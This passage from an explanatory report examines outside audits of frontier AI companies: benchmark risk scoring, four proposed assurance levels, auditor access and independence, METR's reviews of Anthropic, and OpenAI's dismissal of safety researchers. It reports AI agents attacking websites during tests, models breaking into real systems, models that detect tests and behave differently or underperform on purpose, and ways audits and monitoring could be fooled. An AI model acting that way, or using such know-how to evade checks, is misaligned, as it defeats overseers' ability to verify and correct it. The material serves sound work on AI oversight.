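Later criticism of the benchmarks allows a rough check of BenchRisk's scores. Humanity's Last Exam scores a below-average 41 for correctness, which fits FutureHouse's estimate that published research contradicts many of its chemistry and biology answers. BBQ scores 66, well above average, but Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ is more closely related to reasoning than to other tests of bias, so a buyer who took it as a measure of bias could be badly misled. BenchRisk's questions about documentation and procedure may miss this kind of fault, which appears only when someone compares models' results across many tests.

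Statistical checks have weaknesses too. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines audits that slightly alter a test's questions to find out whether it measures what it should. It argues that the way an auditor implements such a check can produce the conclusion without anyone noticing. A careful buyer would want both kinds of evidence and would be more confident where they agree.

There is little sign so far that others have tested the method. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk*, an undated entry in a database of AI tests, reuses the scores for the same 26 benchmarks, 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, and adds no new evidence that the scores are right.

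#### Self-scoring without evidence

McGregor and colleagues want benchmark makers to replace these first scores with their own, because the makers know about practices that aren't in any public document. The makers would also confirm that they have not since undone a mitigation, for example by sharing secret questions with a paying partner. They would not have to provide evidence. The researchers argue that a maker's direct statement in a risk assessment is worth as much as the same statement in a research paper.

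On the podcast, Jacob Haimes doubted that benchmark makers would use BenchRisk. He said that researchers have proposed many such schemes for documenting datasets and benchmarks, and hardly anyone uses them. McGregor replied that BenchRisk is for the few benchmarks that aim to support real decisions, and that their makers can use it to show that they meet a higher standard. His team also plans to keep scoring benchmarks itself, starting with those that developers cite when they release models.

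He considers it reasonable to assume that benchmark makers act in good faith, partly because they could be legally liable if people rely on false claims about a benchmark. Liability does deter companies that sell test results, but it does less to prevent honest mistakes or generous readings of a vague question. The five reviewers' disagreements over BBQ suggest that both would be common, and a maker that wants customers has a reason to choose the generous reading.

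The FrontierMath dispute is a good test of the proposal. Before OpenAI announced its record, an outsider who scored the benchmark from public documents might well have given it points for keeping its problems from developers, because Epoch AI's contract kept the partnership secret. Epoch AI knew that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions, so an honest self-score would have been more accurate. But a dishonest self-score would have looked the same as the outsider's to anyone who hadn't seen the contract.

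## What an audit of an AI developer would examine

An auditor could have found out who held FrontierMath's problems by reading Epoch AI's contract. Much of the evidence about whether an AI company is safe is also in records that outsiders never see, and no benchmark can replace that evidence.

### Why a sound benchmark is not enough

Even a benchmark with none of the faults on BenchRisk's list would measure only one version of one model. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by one part of it.

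Companies have many models, including internal prototypes and versions with fewer safeguards for particular customers. An audit can correctly find that the best-known product is safe and still miss a more dangerous model. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so tests of OpenAI's products would not have covered it. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a series of attacks on business and government websites by agents undergoing tests.

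A product can also become more dangerous without any change to its model if the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. A model that refuses to plan an attack may still help with each step if the user hides the purpose by splitting the task into separate requests.

Some risks have little to do with how a model answers. A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the company's safeguards. Managers may also press a safety team to approve a model in time for its launch, and no test of the model will reveal that.

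Testing also takes a long time to establish very high confidence. A run of 3,000 harmless conversations can only rule out a harm rate above about 1 in 1,000, and a tester needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million uses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient when the stakes require very high confidence. Engineers of such systems also need to thoroughly understand how the system works inside.

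### The scope of an audit

Six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The most detailed proposal for what such auditors should examine is the one that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. It covers companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best, and four kinds of risk:

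- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud or help with biological weapons.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files.
- **Information security**, including theft of weights or customers' data, and sabotage of a model.
- **Emergent social effects**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

The researchers compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or caused no very significant harm. This is good evidence that the list covers the serious harms people report, but not that it covers harms they don't notice. The proposal deliberately leaves out broader changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

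For each kind of risk, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Without the second check, a company could pass easily by claiming very little. Neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI covers emergent social effects, so an audit of legal compliance alone would miss them.

Auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because records of chip use can reveal a model the company hasn't mentioned.

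### Four levels of assurance

An audit can take three weeks or several years, and readers need to know how much confidence it justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the later dates assume heavy investment.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
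| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer says, "We tested this model before release and it fell below our danger threshold." The threshold is 20% on a private set of 200 hacking tasks, and the developer reports a score of 14%.

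#### AAL-1

The auditors examine one system. They can send prompts to several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. They also get a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key staff. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities, but mostly accept the company's statements without checking them.

In the example, the auditors might give the model their own hacking tasks and find that it fails most of them. They could then report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that this version is dangerous. They could not confirm that the developer ran its own test properly or released the version they tested, and more skilled testers might have got the model to complete more of the tasks.

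Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most outside testers get less access. At the time of their report, testers usually had the same access as any customer, sometimes for only a few days before a launch. The researchers count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR saw an unredacted version of a relevant document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The researchers concede that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

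#### AAL-2

At this level the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see parts of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of chip use and past incidents, and the documents behind release decisions. They can remove any safeguard. They also interview staff in several departments to learn whether the developer follows its own policies.

Auditors would rerun some of the developer's hacking tests and check the logs for other runs. If the developer had tried five setups and reported only the lowest score, the auditors would have a good chance of finding out. They would also look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, check that managers had the result before they approved the release, and compare the tested model's statistical fingerprint with that of the version customers use. If they found no problems, they could conclude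 that the developer ran the test as described, got about 14% and followed its own rule.

This conclusion assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors and that the records they didn't check are like the ones they did. Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions in a year and broke its rules in two of them. Auditors who check 20 decisions at random have about an 81% chance of missing both violations.

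Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, whose models are likely to be the first to pose the greatest risks. Auditors working at AAL-2 can catch negligence and selective reporting. Audits at this level mostly require agreed methods and ways to protect trade secrets, not new inventions.

Real investigations may not fit one level. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack could read internal transcripts, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but they had only six days at OpenAI. A report should therefore state the level, what the auditors saw and how long they had.

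#### AAL-3

The auditors can now examine everything the company does. They have full access to every model, can interview anyone relevant and can follow major decisions as they happen. Software continuously monitors the company's models and its use of chips. The auditors still have to trust that this monitoring works, and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

The auditors could now draw conclusions about models the developer never mentioned, for example that no undisclosed training run was larger than an agreed size. If the developer had a stronger internal model that scored 35% on the hacking tasks, the auditors should find it.

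They need that limit because even a small error in a company's computing records could hide the removal of a model's safeguards. A company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days of computing in 90 days. If its records are accurate to within 1%, up to 90,000 chip-days could be unaccounted for. If a small team could strip the safeguards from a finished model with 100 chips in a week, it would use 700 chip-days, less than 1% of that amount.

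Brundage and colleagues give three connected reasons why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors have to show that nothing important is missing, yet someone can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick. They have to monitor continuously to notice such changes as they happen. And they have to do both without exposing the company's secrets.

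One low-tech approach is to place auditors inside the company with at least as much access as its staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedding outside evaluators, but it was still unclear how much access they would get. Embedding evaluators would not bring an audit to AAL-3 if managers could still decide which records the evaluators see.

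#### AAL-4 and the Volkswagen problem

A company determined to cheat could still fool AAL-3 auditors, for instance by tampering with the monitoring. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), a conversation about AVERI's proposals, discusses the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety tests deception-proof.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls differently on the road. Some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency figure cited by BTW Media. The Environmental Law Institute's *When Cars Lie* explains that cheating the test was fairly easy because the test procedures were well known.

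Repeating the official test would have given the same false result every time, and Volkswagen's statements would not have helped either. The company later admitted to repeated false certification and obstruction of justice, and Betts's *The Machine That Knew When It Was Watched* describes how a company official lied to California regulators in person. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

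An AI company could cheat an audit by recognising the auditor's account and giving it a safer model than other users get. Auditors can check for this by using the product through ordinary accounts in other names, but they cannot do this with a model that only employees use.

AAL-4 is meant to detect such deception even by a well-resourced company. Chips would produce tamper-evident records of what they ran, and auditors would dismantle samples of the hardware to look for tampering. They would also inspect buildings at short notice and pay employees who reveal hidden computing. Several teams would check the same facts with separate tools. If three teams each have a 20% chance of missing a deception, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on the same false log, all three could miss it 20% of the time.

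In the hacking example, AAL-4 auditors could conclude that the model in use is the one that scored 14% and that the company isn't hiding a more dangerous version. Their checks would catch an attempt to hide one, assuming nobody has an entirely new way to evade them. The researchers call this level of assurance "treaty-grade" because rival countries might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

But this would not fully solve the Volkswagen problem for AI, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* treats this as the same basic mechanism as Volkswagen's, in which something detects the test and the system's behaviour changes in a concealed way. A whistleblower could have revealed Volkswagen's software because engineers wrote it, but no whistleblower can reveal that an AI model behaves differently in tests if nobody at the company knows.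 Secure hardware records can prove which model is running, but not how it will behave.

The higher levels therefore do more to establish whether a company is honest than whether its tests are good. An AAL-4 audit, for example, could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model scored 14% on a test, even if that score is weak evidence about real attacks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the quality of the tests too, but that depends on a science of evaluation that is still weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested.

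### When findings expire

A correct finding can soon become out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these conditions changed significantly, the finding would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until auditors reviewed it. For example, if the developer lets its model run code, the 14% score may no longer hold.

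How often auditors check something would depend on how quickly it changes. They might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the model's everyday behaviour.

Nobody has agreed how large a change to a model must be to invalidate an audit finding. If even small changes count, auditors will never finish, but a limit that is too loose will leave outdated findings in force. A rule that considers each update separately can also miss gradual change. Suppose the rule requires a new audit only when an update raises the hacking score by at least 2 points. Ten updates that add 1 point each would take the model from 14% to 24%, well over the danger threshold, without a new audit. To catch this, auditors would have to compare each version with the one they examined, not with the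 previous version.

### Access without leaks

Developers have a good reason to limit what auditors see, because a model shared with outsiders can leak. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses this case to illustrate accidental exposure. The report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

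The report distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and often the ability to train it further. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and detailed documentation.

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Prompting is among the least dangerous, but a competitor with enough of the model's answers can still train a copy on them. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation increase the risk at every level of access.

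Auditors can often see sensitive material without being able to take it away. They can work in a secure enclave (a protected part of a computer) or in a system that blocks exports. The developer can screen them, limit their access to what their task requires and give them passwords that expire. Contracts can require them to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

The risk ratings are expert judgements, and the report acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers benefit if people see access as risky, but the report recommends safeguards at every depth of access instead of a general ban. It also found no shared international standard for access in May 2026. Brundage and colleagues had hoped AAL-2 would be nearly or fully ready by then.

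Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can prepare its next model for them. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which secure enclaves protected both sides' secrets, but the trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computing to be practical for large models.

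### The developers' position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, supports a more limited role for outside assessment. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments that "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test a model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology.

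The forum's case is partly practical. Internal teams know their systems best, and few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing, may expose trade secrets, and won't give exactly the same results because models' answers vary. Reviewing documents takes less of both, but can't confirm that safeguards work as intended.

Brundage and colleagues agree with the forum that audits should complement internal work, but they disagree about who decides what outsiders see. In the forum's account, developers choose when and how deeply to involve outside assessors, and give them only the minimum information necessary. A developer could therefore leave out the model that scored 35%. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, AAL-3 auditors could examine anything that concerned them. The forum's report doesn't reject this proposal,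 because it explicitly leaves out broader auditing, but assessments on its terms would rarely go beyond AAL-1.

### Cost and box-ticking

The estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit is small compared with the $15 million that Heiner calculated for writing 1,000 programming tasks. The shortage of people is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred specialists work full-time on outside safety assessment of advanced AI, and long audits of several companies could occupy many of them. Several of the researchers who made this estimate work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they would benefit from more demand.

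Another objection is that audits could turn into box-ticking. Companies that know the checklist can satisfy it without becoming safer, as Goodhart's law predicts. Financial auditing still has this problem after more than a century, and US inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for following procedures at the risk of missing deeper faults. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing an audit's goals but letting auditors adapt their methods. Auditors would search for weaknesses as security testers do when a company hires them to break into its systems.

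Flexible methods make audits harder to compare, and a company may look for the most lenient auditor. Broader audits may also be less consistent. Anka Reuel told NPR that each step from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. The five BenchRisk reviewers reached only moderate agreement on which precautions a single benchmark had taken, and a company is far more complicated than a benchmark. Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone to measure how often auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

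## Whether auditors can be independent

Readers can seldom check the evidence behind an audit, so they have to trust that the auditor would have reported bad news. Yet in many industries the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors may also agree with each other because they all want to keep the company's business.

### How auditors come to depend on a company

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client and expects to keep it for another five years. That future business is worth $1 million. If a critical report makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave, the report costs the auditor $500,000 on average. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest if

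q × L > d × V,

where *q* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, *L* is what the auditor would then lose, *d* is the extra chance of losing the client after an honest report, and *V* is the value of the future business. If only 5% of false reports come to light, exposure has to cost the auditor more than $10 million.

Auditors can be biased without making any such calculation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite research suggesting that people cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

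An auditor can depend on the AI companies it audits even if it doesn't charge them, because it can't do its job without access to their models. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside auditors need a good relationship with a developer to get access to its next model, which puts pressure on them to avoid findings that could end the relationship. Developers also negotiate a separate contract with each auditor, and can use it to influence what the auditor examines, when, and what it publishes.

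Auditors may also depend on AI companies for future jobs. Only a few hundred people specialize in this work, and for many of them an AI company is an obvious next employer. Those who hope to work for a company have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on whether changing the rules makes auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

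Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors skipped the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

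- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

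To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with the repeat readings. For each pollutant *p* they calculated

Δₚ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings.

They averaged these differences over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of 0 meant that the auditor's readings matched on average, so an auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could still score 0. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

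Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. For suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the ordinary auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

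| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings by auditors, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The last row is the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit minus the share that the colleges found. The reform cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

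Plants under the reformed system also polluted less. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

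The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

In the inequality, random assignment and a fixed fee brought *d* close to zero, since a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for an honest report. The repeat readings raised *q*, and the higher fee and the accuracy bonus raised *L*. The experiment changed all of these together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A higher fee without checks would leave plants free to bribe auditors, and checks would achieve little if plants could still hire auditors known to be lenient.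 Some separate evidence supports the bonus, since the pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when it began.

### What could carry over to AI

A fixed fee from a central pool would work much the same way for AI companies as for textile plants. Random assignment is harder. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, and they all did the same kind of work. AI assessors are fewer and more specialised. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio assesses biological risks, so a lottery could assign biology specialists to test a model for deception. Limiting the lottery to qualified assessors would leave only one or two candidates for each speciality, too few for randomisation to make much difference. But an outside body could still choose the auditor, and the company could not dismiss that auditor for an unwelcome report.

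Random checks also deter less when auditors have few clients. A Gujarat team could audit at most 15 plants a year. Suppose it invented its readings at all 15, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit. The chance of at least one repeat visit would be 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. At the same rate, an AI auditor with two clients would face a 36% chance. An overseer would have to recheck most AI audits to deter a dishonest auditor as effectively.

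The biggest obstacle is that there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI company is. Two people who measure emissions from the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests that one of them is careless or lying. A second team can check parts of an AI audit in the same way, such as how many times a developer ran a test or whether the released model is the one the first team examined. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether the risk of a catastrophe is low or moderate.

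Accuracy bonuses could apply only to the facts in an audit, because a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor's judgement would reward auditors for guessing what the other will write. They would leave out unusual concerns first.

### Who could pay instead

Outside assessment of AI companies currently gets its money from philanthropy and from the companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for the companies' contracts may become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list several alternatives:

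- insurers that cover AI companies
- a pool that a regulator administers
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work
- a levy on the whole industry, run by an industry body or an independent one
- some combination of these.

The proposal describes insurers and regulators as especially promising. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want accurate audits, especially for harms that the policy fully covers. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion one, so the insurer has little reason to pay for an audit that distinguishes between them. Two of the proposal's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from a larger role for insurers.

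Business customers would want to know about harms to themselves and their own clients, but might not pay to find out whether a thief could steal the model. A levy avoids that problem and need not be large. At a rate of 0.1%, a company with revenue of $10 billion would pay $10 million, about ten times the lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. The company also could not punish an auditor by withholding the money. But if an industry body chose the auditors, its members might still prefer lenient ones.

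Brundage and colleagues think there is too little evidence about how well these models work to recommend any of them. The Gujarat experiment supports payment from a central pool, but only in combination with assigned auditors and repeat checks.

AVERI, the institute behind the proposal, gets most of its money from donations by philanthropies and individuals, so it doesn't need to please AI companies to pay its staff. But a donor who owns shares in an AI company could benefit from a favourable audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which would let readers look for such conflicts.

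METR, which has reviewed several companies' safety claims, is also funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that companies give it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which they charge for use). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It would therefore lose something valuable if a company ended the relationship.

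### An auditor of auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to oversee the accountants who audit public companies in the United States. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need the government's final approval. They also suggest several grades of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities.

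Other rules would reduce dependence on individual companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to find an auditor that accepts weaker terms. Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. But long ones would exclude many of the people who best understand how these companies work, and auditors are already short of staff.

Gujarat's experience is a warning against relying on accreditation. Before the experiment, the state already had most of the rules a reformer might ask for. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. The false reports continued because the regulator did very little to oversee the auditors' work. It thought the reports were too unreliable to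 use against polluters, so its reviews were mostly a formality.

An overseer of AI auditors would therefore need to repeat some of their work, as the engineering colleges did. It would need the same access to AI companies as the auditors and staff with similar skills, probably hired from the same small group of specialists. The American system also leaves a basic conflict of interest in place. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US financial markets regulator supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

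### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic shows how depending on a company for access and permission to publish can affect even a reviewer that takes no fees. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

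Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They based their review only on the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public version. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and it did not include the tests and interviews that even an AAL-1 audit would have included.

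METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on all three. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment.

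METR's agreement is weak evidence about later models because it depends on capabilities, the part of the argument most certain to change. A company can keep its safeguards from one model to the next, but it builds each new model to be more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

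METR's reviewers saw examples in the internal version of the report that were missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell readers this but could not share the examples, so readers cannot judge how much weaker the monitoring is.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR says it did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. This is good evidence that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic and that Anthropic let it do so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

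Readers cannot judge the veto's general effect from these reviews, because a review that a company blocks is never published. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also choose milder words from the start, which would not show up in a list of removed passages. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has promised outside evaluators more access.

#### More access and more redactions

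METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From mid-August to late October, it analysed internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. If the risk was low in July mainly because capabilities were limited, this faster improvement makes METR's October agreement likely to go out of date sooner.

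The terms for publication also differed. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic made extensive redactions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that these included some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk.

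Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious reason, but outsiders would need an overseer with access to the full text to tell them how many of the redactions it justifies.

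The two assessments suggest that an auditor with deeper access may be able to publish less. METR saw only one document in October and published its whole review. In November it saw far more, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. METR's staff also did not fully agree about the evidence. The review calls it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was not part of the team, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

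Giving an auditor access can reveal problems even before the auditor reads anything. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

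#### The case against METR as a check

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

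METR's published criticism is evidence that these ties don't make it a rubber stamp, although nobody can know what a more distant reviewer would have written. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR after a critical report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR has removed the fee from *V* in the earlier inequality, but the company still controls *d*.

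An evaluator can reduce this dependence by working with several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same pilot assessment. If one of them refused next time, its absence would be obvious, and METR could still assess the other three.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to answer its questions, and the company can fire those employees. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

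OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that, but it did not publicly explain how.

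The researchers give a different account. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes or describes posts in which Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

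Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three said Balesni removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

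Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect its secrets even when it works with auditors, and an employee authorised to talk to METR can still share something the rules forbid. But a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could use a vague confidentiality rule as a pretext. The messages to METR and the exact wording of the policy would help show which account fits better.

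METR published its highly critical report in August, before the dismissals, so the dispute is not evidence that METR softened its findings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not connect the dismissals with the Hugging Face investigation. The main evidence for that connection is Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him.

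The dismissal may hamper later audits regardless of who is right about it. METR's investigators had only six days in OpenAI's offices, so they needed employees to explain the records quickly and tell them where to look. Employees who have seen a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR, and who don't know what he did wrong, have a reason to say as little as possible. An auditor would struggle to tell whether they were holding back or didn't know the answer.

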